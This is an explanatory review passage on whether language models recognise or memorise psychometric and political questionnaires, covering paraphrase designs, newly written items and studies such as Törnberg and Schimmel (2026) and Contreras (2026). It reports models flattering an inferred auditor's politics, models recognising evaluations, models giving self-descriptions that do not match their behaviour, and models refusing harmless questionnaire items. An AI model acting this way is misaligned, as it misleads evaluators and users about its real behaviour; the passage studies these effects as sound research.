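Models readily recognise political questionnaires. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the Political Compass Test and questions from the Pew Research Center. When they asked the models to describe who was likely asking, 94% of 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. The models often gave the multiple-choice format as the reason.

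It is harder to tell whether this recognition changed the answers. With an ordinary prompt, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of 500 politically divisive Pew questions. Telling a model that the asker was a university researcher auditing AI changed its figure by no more than 5 percentage points. This may have made little difference because the models already answered as if a researcher was asking. But the result would be the same if they had recognised the questionnaire and this had not affected their answers.

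The asker's politics mattered much more. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' fell to 14–43%. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With the ordinary prompt, the models chose the option that Democrats prefer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel think the usual left-leaning scores arise partly because the models adjust their answers to suit an imagined researcher who wants left-leaning ones.

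That is plausible, since the models clearly adapt their answers when the asker states a political identity. But the experiment varied what the prompt revealed about the asker, not whether the models recognised a questionnaire. A model might also name the Democratic option as the expected answer because it considers that option correct.

Researchers who give models the PVQ-40 often reveal in the prompt what the test is. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave it to ten models with prompts that named the questionnaire or said that values were being assessed. Across five versions of the prompt, the value scores typically varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for the models' choices in realistic dilemmas. The comparison is rough because the two tasks use different scales, but it suggests that PVQ-40 answers are more sensitive to the surrounding instructions.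 It does not show how the models would have answered if they had not recognised the questionnaire as a values test.

Presenting one item at a time doesn't necessarily hide a test either. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) used prompts with a single PVQ-40 portrait, but kept the six standard answers and the instruction to read descriptions of different people. Plisiecki and colleagues also gave models one item per prompt, but told them in the first line that they were completing a psychometric questionnaire. With prompts like these, a model could recognise the test from a single item, so comparing single items with batches would understate the effect of recognition.

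Survey researchers sometimes disguise what they are measuring by asking people to judge short descriptions, or vignettes, in which several details vary at once. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study prejudice in people and eleven language models. In one set of vignettes, respondents rated how close a relationship they could accept with a person of a given religion, nationality and employment status. Human respondents still showed bias against Muslims, whereas some models rated people from Syria more favourably than people from Poland.

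Weeber and colleagues concluded that the disguise, which reduces socially desirable answers in people, does not reduce them in instruction-tuned models. They suspect that simply mentioning a marginalised group triggers behaviour the models learned in training. If so, a model could give the approved answer without recognising a test, and hiding the questionnaire would not remove the problem. However, they did not measure whether the models recognised the disguised questionnaire.

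A more direct experiment would change how readily a model recognises a test while keeping the prompt the same. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this by altering the internal activity of several open models. On one set of prompts, the share of responses in which the model QwQ showed awareness of an evaluation fell from 17.7% to 0.8% or rose to 57.9%, depending on the direction of the change. Those experiments concerned safety, but researchers could use the same technique to compare a model's answers to identical PVQ-40 prompts when it is more and less likely to recognise the test.

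## Reworded items: what a paraphrase can and cannot show

A simple way to check for memorised answers is to reword an item and see whether the model's answer changes. This requires no access to the training data. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 on the Big Five Inventory, rephrased the items "to ensure their novelty to the model". But only the wording of a paraphrase is new, and neither a changed nor an unchanged answer is easy to interpret.

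Suppose a model rates "It is important to him to be rich" 5 and "He would like to have plenty of money" 4. The gap might come from memory of the published portrait. It might also come from a difference in meaning, since many people would like plenty of money without considering it important. Or the model may be sensitive to wording in general and would answer any two phrasings of a question differently, whether or not it had seen either before.

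If the model rates both versions 5, it may still have matched the paraphrase to the original item and reproduced the remembered answer. This is realistic, since training on paraphrases left a clear trace in the detection experiment by Shihab and colleagues. The model may also have identified both versions as measures of power and answered accordingly. A paraphrase test can therefore detect only the part of a familiarity effect that depends on the exact words.

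### A fair comparison

The published wording of an item is one of many that its authors could have chosen. To a model with no special memory of it, it is just another version. The gap between the original and a paraphrase should then be about as large, on average, as the gap between two paraphrases. That suggests the following comparison:

excess gap = average gap between the original and its paraphrases − average gap between pairs of paraphrases

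General sensitivity to wording raises both averages by the same amount, so it cancels out. Any remaining difference comes from something that sets the original apart from the paraphrases, which may be the model's familiarity with it.

Researchers also need to know how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeating an item gives practically the same answer and can't show how much answers vary by chance. At higher temperatures, two runs of the same item will sometimes disagree. A paraphrase can't be expected to agree with the original better than exact repeats agree with each other. If repeats correlate at 0.60, a paraphrase that correlates with the original at 0.55 agrees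 with it almost as well as an exact repeat does.

The choice of measure also affects what a paraphrase can show. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses two. The mismatch rate is how often the most probable answer changes between versions. The Jensen-Shannon distance compares the probabilities of all the answers, so it also changes when the probability of "very important" falls from 90% to 60%. That fall would change an average score but not the mismatch rate, because "very important" is still the most probable answer.

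### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher gives a model three PVQ-40 portraits for power and three paraphrases of each. The model rates every version five times on a scale from 1 to 6, and the researcher averages the ratings.

| | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Portrait B | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
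| Portrait C | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Power score | 3.87 | 4.20 | 3.93 | 3.47 |

If the researcher had used only the first paraphrase, they would have found that rewording changed every rating by a full point. On a six-point scale, that would look like strong evidence of memorised answers.

The other paraphrases suggest otherwise. For portrait A, the original differs from its paraphrases by 1.0, 0.8 and 1.8. Across all three portraits, the nine gaps between original and paraphrase average 1.02. But the paraphrases of portrait A also differ from one another, by 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and the nine gaps between paraphrases average 0.98. The excess gap is 1.02 − 0.98 = 0.04, practically zero. If exact repeats differed by about 0.2, the researcher could conclude that this model is very sensitive to wording but responds to the published wording as it does to any other.

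Researchers should compare the power scores as well, because a consistent shift in the ratings may barely change the average gap. Suppose familiarity had raised all three original ratings by one point, to 6.0, 3.4 and 5.2. The average gap between originals and paraphrases would rise only from 1.02 to 1.13, since some of the original ratings would move closer to the paraphrases' ratings. But the power score would rise to 4.87, well above the score from any paraphrase.

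Three paraphrases are too few to show convincingly that a model responds differently to the original wording. If all four versions are interchangeable, the original has a 50% chance of producing either the highest or the lowest score. With *k* paraphrases the chance is 2/(*k* + 1), so it takes 39 paraphrases to bring it down to 5%. Testing several constructs or models helps, but related models often make the same mistakes, so their results aren't independent evidence.

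A large excess gap doesn't prove familiarity either. If one program wrote all the paraphrases, they may share a style, such as being longer and blander than the original. They would then resemble one another more than they resemble the original, which could produce an excess gap even in a model that had never seen any of them. A researcher could check for this by running an unpublished questionnaire through the same program, since any excess gap there can't come from memory of its items.

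### Checking the versions with people

Giving people both the original and paraphrased items can help separate the effects of meaning from those of memory. Hardly anyone knows the PVQ-40 by heart, so if a sample of adults scores higher on the original than on the paraphrases, the change in wording is almost certainly responsible. The researcher can then subtract the human gap from the model's gap, using people in place of the unexposed model in the familiarity-effect formula given earlier. The substitution is imperfect because models can react to changes that people barely notice, such as typing errors.

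Finding no significant difference between two versions doesn't show that they are equivalent, since a small sample can miss even a large difference. An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a margin the researchers consider negligible. The margin has to be smaller than the effect under study. A test with a margin of 0.5 points, for example, can't support a claim about a familiarity effect of 0.3 points.

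Most researchers who reword items for models ask a few people to read the new versions instead. This is cheaper but a much weaker check. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), annotators judged 202 machine-made paraphrases of scenarios about conflicting values. Their agreement on whether a paraphrase suited the value it was meant to express was 0.527, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When agreement is only moderate, it is hard to attribute a model's different answer to memorization, because the paraphrase may have changed the item's meaning.

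### Early rewordings of the Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test has the longest record of rewording. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that gave it to language models and found only three that had tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt. Hartmann and colleagues had tried five versions, and GPT-3.5 appeared substantially more centrist when they negated the propositions. Feng and colleagues had written six paraphrases of the propositions and of the prompt around them, and found that stability varied by model.

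Röttger and colleagues left the propositions unchanged and reworded only the question in front of them, for instance from "What is your opinion on" to "What is your view on". They wrote ten such questions and tested two models at a temperature of zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models give the same answers to paraphrased propositions, although it is often cited as evidence that they don't.

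On 14 of the 62 propositions, Mistral 7B agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. GPT-3.5 did so on 23. Between the two most distant wordings, Mistral's economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 and GPT-3.5's from −1.5 to −3.2, on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Both shifts are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020.

The propositions themselves stayed the same in this experiment, so the models could have used whatever they remembered about them under all ten wordings. Their economic scores still moved by 1.7 to 2.4 points. Shifts of that size in similar models are therefore not evidence of disrupted memory.

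In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used the same ten questions on four small open models. The wording again strongly affected the economic scores, but its effect on the social scores was less uniform. Changing the temperature and other text-generation settings made little difference.

### Rewording the propositions themselves

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reworded the propositions to separate the effect of language from the effect of wording. They mainly wanted to know whether a model's political score depends on the language of the test. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French. They sent each proposition in its own request, four times, at a temperature of 0.5.

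To paraphrase the propositions, the researchers used the translation program DeepL to translate each one into German and back, which limited their own influence on the wording. This process changed 53 of the 62 English propositions, 57 of the Spanish and 59 of the French.

The models answered the original and reworded English propositions similarly, item by item. The correlation between their average answers to the two versions was 0.81 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.91 and 0.95 for the other four models. Across all models and languages, the correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.97.

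With the reworded items, four of the five models scored further to the right on the English economic scale, by 0.906 to 2.469 points. With the original wording, the five models' scores spanned only 1.41 points. All five stayed on the left, but a reader comparing one model's original score with another's reworded score could easily get their order wrong.

### How similar answers can give different scores

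A correlation measures whether the same propositions get high and low answers in both versions. It uses all 62 propositions and mostly reflects the large contrast between those a model accepts and those it rejects. The economic score is a sum over only 18 of them, so small changes in the same political direction add up.

To calculate the score, Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave each answer a number of points, positive for right-wing answers and negative for left-wing ones, and then used a published conversion:

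economic score = sum of points / 8 + 0.38

A shift of 0.906 therefore requires a change of 7.25 points in the sum, or 0.4 per economic proposition. A shift of 2.469 requires 19.75 points, or 1.1 per proposition.

An invented example shows how little has to change. Suppose answers are coded from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), and a model strongly disagrees with 31 propositions and agrees with the other 31. When the propositions are reworded, it gives the same answers to 56 of them and moves one step toward the political right on the other six, all of them economic. It now disagrees rather than strongly disagrees with three right-wing statements, and disagrees with three left-wing statements that it had agreed with.

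The correlation between the two sets of answers is still 0.95. But if each step is worth 2 points, the sum rises by 12 and the economic score by 12/8 = 1.5. If three of the six changes had gone left instead, the correlation could have been the same and the score would not have moved. So a high correlation between the two sets of answers doesn't guarantee a stable score.

### Was it memory?

Random variation probably does not explain most of the shift. The English economic scores had standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.70 across the four runs. If the reworded versions varied as much, the averages of two sets of four runs would seldom differ by chance by more than about 0.6, or about 1.0 for Qwen-2.5, the least stable model. These limits are rough because four runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

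We would expect memorization to shift answers in the direction that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found. Many published studies report that chatbots score left of center on this test, and a model that had learned those answers might repeat them more reliably for the original propositions than for unfamiliar versions.

The results in the other languages add something. With the official questionnaires, GPT-3.5 scored 2.13 points further right in Spanish than in English, but with the reworded ones it scored 0.03 points further left. Rewording must therefore have moved its English score 2.16 points further right than its Spanish score. The same subtraction works for every model:

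| Model | Correlation between English versions | How much further right rewording moved English than Spanish | How much further right it moved English than French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 1.84 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.34 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large | 0.91 | −0.16 | 0.22 |

Something about the English rewording was unusual. Models have probably seen the English version of the test far more often than the others, so a familiarity effect could explain this. But translating the propositions into German and back could equally have distorted a few of the English ones, for example by changing a "should" to a "must", and every model would have read the same distorted text.

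Rewording that only made the propositions vaguer would probably still move the scores to the right. The models' original scores were between −4.9 and −6.3, far from the centre, so milder or more random answers would move the scores towards it. This could also explain why GPT-3.5 looked more centrist in the earlier test with negated propositions.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues made only one round-trip paraphrase per language, so nobody can calculate the gap between two English paraphrases. For Spanish and French, they also had new translations made directly from the English questionnaire. In Spanish, the new translation changed 55 of the 62 propositions but moved the economic scores by only 0.34 to 0.59 points. In French, the scores moved by 0.09 to 0.98 points, some to the left and some to the right. Most of the English shifts may therefore be larger than a change of wording normally produces,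 but this comparison is between different languages and different ways of rewording.

They also collected the answers to the original and reworded questionnaires in separate sessions, so they do not attribute the shifts to wording alone. A company can change a model between sessions without changing the model's name. The nine English propositions that were unchanged after translation into German and back provide a check. If the answers to those nine also shifted, rewording did not cause those shifts.

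A better test would use several English paraphrases from different translators, check them with people, and mix them with the originals in one session. Memorization would become a serious explanation if the model then scored further left on the original wording than on nearly all the paraphrases.

### Parallel forms and exact repeats

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) came closer to the needed design, but their statements were about feelings and inner life instead of values. They built on the study that gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, and wrote a new questionnaire with two scales. One scale covers claims that assistants usually avoid, such as distress and loss of control, and the other covers claims that assistants readily make, such as warmth and a sense of meaning.

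Each scale has 24 items, and each item has three forms: the original, a paraphrase, and a new item on the same topic. For example, the original "Unable to relax" is paraphrased as "I find it hard to relax", and the new item is also about staying physically tense when nothing is wrong. The researchers gave all three forms to 41 models in July 2026. They also repeated two items word for word within each form to measure directly the ceiling on agreement between forms.

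| Form | Correlation between exact repeats, first item | Correlation between exact repeats, second item |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| New item | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The models answered at a temperature of 1, so their answers varied partly by chance. Even so, the figures are low for identical sentences. Single-item answers correlated at 0.56 on average with the same models' answers from about eight months earlier. Two administrations within the earlier study had correlated at 0.53, so most of the disagreement came from chance and very little from the passage of time. A paraphrase therefore can't be expected to correlate with the original at 0.9, because repeated answers to the original wording don't correlate that strongly with each other.

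The higher figures for the original wording could reflect memorization, since a model might answer a familiar sentence more steadily, but they could easily come from differences in the answer scales or from chance. The original items kept their various scales while the other forms used a seven-point scale, and each figure is based on one item and 41 models.

Averaging 24 items removes much of the noise. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 across the three forms, compared with 0.27 for scores on different scales. Scores on the original items correlated at about 0.93 with those from eight months before, which is the ceiling for this comparison. Rewording the items, and even changing their content, therefore preserved the ordering of the models almost as well as rerunning the same text did.

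One property of individual items changed when the items were reworded. For each item, Plisiecki and colleagues calculated how much the models' answers about themselves varied, relative to their answers when imitating a typical person. The correlation with the same figures from the earlier study was 0.54 for the original wording, 0.39 for the paraphrases and 0.11 for the new items. The last two should be judged against 0.54, the most agreement that was possible. By that standard, the paraphrases kept about 70% of the agreement and the new items about 20%. The researchers concluded that this statistic depends on an item's exact wording, and they score models only on whole scales.

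The 0.84 correlation, like the one for the Political Compass Test, would stay high even if familiarity with the original items made every model report slightly less distress on them. Detecting such an effect requires comparing the forms' average scores, after adjusting for their different answer scales.

### Reworded values questionnaires

The World Values Survey has received the most attention. In an early test, *The Generation Gap* (2024) used eight versions of the prompt and got inconsistent answers to 56.3% of the survey's questions. Most of the disagreements were small, since for 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or those next to it.

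Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, reworded 62 survey questions. They had a language model write two new versions of each, one a full paraphrase and the other with five words replaced by synonyms, and checked the results by hand. Other versions contained typing errors or changed the answer options. Nine models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama 3, answered every version 25 times.

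The researchers separated consistency (whether a model repeats its answer to an identical prompt) from robustness (whether its distribution of answers stays the same when the prompt changes). Every model was sensitive to paraphrasing, but the larger models were more consistent and more robust. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often reproduced their original distribution exactly for more than half of the questions, while the smallest Llama did so for fewer than 5% on average.

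Exact reproduction is a strict standard for a model that answers partly at random. Suppose a model picks one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If it answers the same question 25 times on two occasions, the two sets will contain the same number of each answer only about 19% of the time. Some of the small models' apparent sensitivity to wording must therefore be ordinary inconsistency. Comparing two batches of 25 answers to each original question would show how much.

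*QSTN* (2025), which presents software for giving questionnaires to models, summarises these results and notes that typing errors and paraphrases both destabilised answers more than swapping letters within a word did. A typing error doesn't change a question's meaning, so changes in meaning can't fully explain the unstable answers. But it does alter the familiar text, so memorisation remains a possible explanation, as does a general sensitivity to small changes in the text.

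*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) found that questions unrelated to values don't give a good estimate of a model's general sensitivity to wording. The paper compared factual tests with the World Values Survey, the Political Compass Test and ValueBench, a collection of value questions, using models from four families. Its measure was the share of prompt versions that got a model's most common answer to a question.

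| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion and value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for some words | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different order of answer options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

When the researchers paraphrased the instruction, answers to opinion questions deviated 11.2% of the time, compared with 6.2% for factual questions. A baseline from factual questions would therefore be too low for opinion questions, and would make ordinary instability look like memorization. The order of the options affected answers far more than any rewording did, so a paraphrase test has to keep that order fixed.

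For the PVQ-40, the closest thing to a comparison of scores is the experiment with rewritten portraits in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. The models' results on the original and rewritten portraits correlated at 0.72 on average, but the rewriting was meant to hide what the portraits measure as well as change their wording.

Nobody seems to have published a model's scores on a reworded Moral Foundations Questionnaire. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) asked several models all 30 scored questions ten times each, so it has exact repeats but no paraphrases. Asking the original and ten paraphrases of every question, ten times each, would take 3,300 requests per model, compared with the 18,600 that Rupprecht and colleagues sent to each of theirs.

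## Newly written items and dilemmas

A newly written item that measures how much someone values power, such as "She wants to be the one who decides how the department spends its budget", has no published original, so no training text shows how people usually rate it. If a model answers many such items the way it answers published ones, memory of particular items can't explain its scores on the published questionnaire. Paraphrased items can't support that conclusion, because a model can match a paraphrase to the original and reuse what it learned about it.

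A model that answers the new items differently is harder to interpret, because the difference need not be a familiarity effect. One of the published portraits for power describes someone who cares about being rich, and plenty of people don't care about that but do want a say over budgets. A new item can also be more extreme than the old one, harder to follow, or set in a culture the model knows less about. Or it may be a bad item. Psychologists have spent decades checking the published questionnaires on people, and new items usually haven't been tested this way.

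### An early comparison with moral dilemmas

One of the first direct comparisons used the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Kohlberg described six stages, grouped into three levels. At the lowest level, people reason from punishment and self-interest. At the middle, "conventional" level, they reason from approval, law and social order. At the "post-conventional" level (stages 5 and 6), they reason from principles such as fairness and individual rights, even when these conflict with the law. Critics object that the theory favours individualistic cultures and neglects intuition and emotion.

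Each part of the test presents a story with a moral dilemma. In the best-known story, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Respondents say what he should do, rate the importance of 12 considerations, and rank the four most important. Most of the considerations represent a stage, but some are meaningless and are included to catch careless respondents.

The main result, the P-score, depends on how the respondent ranks the considerations, not on the decision about Heinz. A post-conventional consideration earns 4 points in first place, 3 in second, 2 in third and 1 in fourth, and the sum is multiplied by 10. If a respondent ranks considerations 12, 7, 3 and 9 first to fourth, and only 12 and 3 are post-conventional, the P-score is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. The test has no correct answers, but unlike the PVQ-40 it treats a higher score as a sign of more developed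 reasoning.

In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave seven models five of the test's six original dilemmas and four new ones. They left out the sixth, about giving a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers, because most models would not answer it. They wrote the new dilemmas partly to cover more cultures and partly so that the models could not have seen them before. Each model answered 48 versions of every dilemma, with the considerations and answer options in different orders. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

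GPT-4 had the highest average, 55.68. Graduate students typically score between 53 and 63, and college students and average adults between 40 and 46. GPT-3 averaged 29.84, about what random ranking would give.

Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, reused all nine dilemmas and published scores for each. Their English average for GPT-4 is also 55.68, so the data are probably the same.

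| Dilemma | Random ranking | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz: steal the drug? (old) | 25.0 | 64.0 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
| Student: occupy a building in protest? (old) | 33.3 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Newspaper: stop a controversial school paper? (old) | 25.0 | 87.1 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
| Webster: hire a minority candidate in a biased town? (old) | 33.3 | 39.8 | 22.1 | 28.1 |
| Prisoner: report a reformed escapee? (old) | 25.0 | 30.7 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
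| Timmy: attend a wedding or fix a security bug? (new) | 33.3 | 67.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 |
| Rajesh: rent a home by hiding that he eats meat? (new) | 33.3 | 41.2 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| Monica: give a sick friend first authorship? (new) | 33.3 | 63.8 | 46.0 | 60.3 |
| Auroria: share clean energy with a hostile neighbour? (new) | 33.3 | 50.3 | 56.5 | 51.3 |
| **Average, old** | 28.3 | 55.6 | 39.6 | 38.4 |
| **Average, new** | 33.3 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 62.0 |

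The random scores differ because some dilemmas have three post-conventional considerations and others have four. A random ranking earns 3/12 or 4/12 of the 100 available points.

Familiarity doesn't seem to simply raise scores, since the models did not consistently do better on the old dilemmas. All seven did poorly on two old ones, Prisoner and Webster, while most did well on Newspaper, which is old, and on Timmy, which is new. GPT-4's averages on the old and new dilemmas are nearly equal, despite its poor score on Rajesh. ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat scored about 19 and 24 points higher on the new dilemmas, and the higher random baseline accounts for only 5 points of each difference.

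The table contains one sign that GPT-4 may have known the original test better than the other two models did. It beat them on all five old dilemmas, by 16 to 17 points on average, but came last on the new ones. However, much of the reversal comes from the Rajesh dilemma, a story about vegetarian neighbours in northern India. Without it, GPT-4 averages 60.6 on the new dilemmas, against 57.8 for ChatGPT and 59.8 for Llama 2 Chat. Four new dilemmas are too few to tell whether GPT-4 lacked a remembered answer or just handled that one story badly.

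The new dilemmas also lack a human baseline. The researchers decided among themselves which stage each new consideration represented, and rewrote those they couldn't agree on. The human score ranges come from the original test. If people also scored 20 points higher on the new dilemmas, we couldn't learn anything about language models from the gap for ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat.

It is also unclear how familiar the models were with the old dilemmas, since Tanmay and colleagues did not test recall. They had to buy the test from the University of Alabama, but by one estimate about 400 studies used it between 1974 and 1988 alone, and the Heinz story appears in many textbooks. The training data therefore probably included descriptions of the test, even if it did not include all its considerations.

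The new dilemmas have since become easier to find than the old ones. Tanmay and colleagues printed all four in full in 2023. A year later, Khandelwal and colleagues used one of them, Timmy's dilemma, to explain the test because they weren't allowed to reprint an original. The new dilemmas were supposed to be the unseen half of the comparison, but they may well appear more often than the old ones in a current model's training data.

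### Generated moral vignettes

The Moral Foundations Vignettes, from 2015, use concrete scenes to measure the same concerns as the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Each is a sentence about somebody doing something objectionable, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and respondents rate how wrong it is. The human ratings are published, so models could have memorised them.

Results with the original vignettes suggest that models don't simply repeat those norms. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 of the vignettes to 21 models and compared their answers with those of a nationally representative American sample. Most models judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were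 further from the human averages. Larger models tend to remember more text, so if they were recalling the published averages, their answers should have been closer to the human ones. The models may still remember the vignettes themselves, and only new vignettes can test whether that affects their answers.

For *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write more vignettes for each of the five moral foundations and for harmless breaches of social norms. This brought the total to 1,325, of which over 90% are new. In an original vignette about emotional harm, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play, and in a generated one, a girl points and smirks when a stranger drops their phone on a train.

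Experts reviewed every generated vignette for clarity and fit with its foundation. The researchers also asked 39 people, mostly doctoral students, to rate samples of the original and generated vignettes from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). The originals averaged 3.45 and the generated ones 3.31. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than about 0.3 points.

These items were checked more carefully than most new ones, but a comparison with the originals would still have limits. Suppose a model rated the original vignettes 0.4 points more wrong than the new ones. Subtracting the human gap of 0.14 would leave a possible familiarity effect of 0.26. But the human data fit a gap anywhere from about 0 to 0.3, so the effect could be as small as 0.1 or as large as 0.4. Two vignettes rated equally wrong may also measure different concerns. For example, raters might judge a vignette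 meant to be about loyalty wrong because someone in it gets hurt.

Yu and colleagues pooled the old and new vignettes in their analysis, as they did not set out to measure familiarity, so their results don't show whether models answer the two kinds differently or represent them differently internally. They have released their code and data, so other researchers could check both.

Their main experiment does give some indirect evidence. A model's internal state as it reads a vignette is a long list of numbers. For each foundation, the researchers took the average state for its vignettes and subtracted the average for other vignettes. The difference gave them a direction in which to push a model's state. They did this to 14 open models while the models answered a revised version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score changed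 roughly in proportion to how hard they pushed.

Pushing the models towards care also changed their answers to a 21-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. The researchers had made six predictions about these changes, including that universalism would rise and tradition would fall. Across the six predictions and 14 models, 76% of the changes were in the predicted direction.

The directions came mostly from vignettes that no model had seen, yet they affected answers to published questionnaires. This would be surprising if models answered the published items only by recalling a rating for each one. The experiment can't rule out a smaller familiarity effect in addition to the shared representation.

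### From 71 personality items to 8,000 questions

Old and new items are hard to compare when the format changes too, as it does in TRAIT, the personality test that Tice and colleagues used. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, started with the 44 items of the BFI and the 27 of the Short Dark Triad. They had GPT-4 expand these 71 items into 1,600 more specific descriptions and then write five scenarios for each, for a total of 8,000 questions.

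For example, the item about being outgoing and sociable led to a description of someone who prefers sociable hobbies to solitary ones. One scenario based on this description concerns a person who walks to clear their mind but has found the walks less peaceful since friends began to join. The model must choose among four suggestions, two typical of an extravert and two of an introvert. Its extraversion score is the percentage of questions on which it chooses an extraverted option.

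Models scored differently on TRAIT than on the BFI, but the tasks were also different. On TRAIT, models gave advice instead of describing themselves, and chose between actions instead of rating their agreement. They also refused less often. When eight models had to answer in their own words, they refused 54% of the BFI items and only 3% of TRAIT's Big Five questions. Any of these differences could affect the scores, so the mismatch is not evidence that the models had memorised the BFI.

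The experiment's paraphrase test is more informative. If models relied on remembered wording, paraphrasing should change their answers to the old items more than their answers to the new ones. Paraphrasing changed 22.9% of answers on the BFI and 24.5% on the corresponding part of TRAIT, which is no sign of memorisation. On the Short Dark Triad, it changed 27.3% of answers, against 16.8% for TRAIT's questions on the same traits. Memorisation could produce this gap, but the BFI should then show one too, since Han and colleagues later found stronger signs of contamination for the BFI than for the Short Dark Triad. The comparison is also rough because the old and new items have different answer options, and most of the eight models were small.

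TRAIT also shows how much answers vary between new items meant to measure the same thing. For agreeableness, models split their choices three to two across the five scenarios for 51.9% of descriptions, and four to one for another 36.4%. A three-to-two split means that 6 of the 10 possible pairs of scenarios have opposite answers, and a four-to-one split means that 4 do. So two scenarios based on the same description got opposite answers about 46% of the time (0.519 × 0.6 + 0.364 × 0.4). For narcissism, the figure is only 19%.

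Neither scenario in these pairs was more familiar than the other. A researcher who writes one new agreeableness item for each published one should therefore expect many contradictory answers, even from a model with no memory of the questionnaire. Averaging over many new items reduces this problem, as long as they aren't all biased in the same direction.

### Unseen items can still give misleading scores

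Using new items removes one possible cause of misleading answers. A model may still describe itself in a way that doesn't match its behaviour.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this with 300 new items about the habits of AI assistants, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The items concern style and conduct more than values. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras then sorted 100 items into five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

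Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how strongly the items of a scale correlate, was at least 0.93 out of a maximum of 1 on all five scales, which is excellent by the usual standards. The questionnaire was new, so familiarity with it can't explain this consistency. That weakens any argument that consistent answers to the PVQ-40 must come from memorising it.

But the scores barely predicted how the models behaved. Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings was 0.09. The highest was 0.40, for verbosity, though with only 25 models even that figure is uncertain. For guardedness, which the raters judged most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded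 than average.

The form of the new items mattered too. Contreras wrote 240 of them as direct statements and 60 as scenarios with four options, covering the same 12 tendencies. The models' rankings on the two forms were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Researchers comparing old items in one form with new items in the other could mistake such a disagreement for an effect of contamination.

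Even these items covered familiar subjects. Contreras chose tendencies that AI safety research already discussed, so the models' training data could have included claims that assistants are too cautious or too wordy. A model can't recall a newly written item, but it can still draw on other text about the subject from its training data.

### When a language model writes the items

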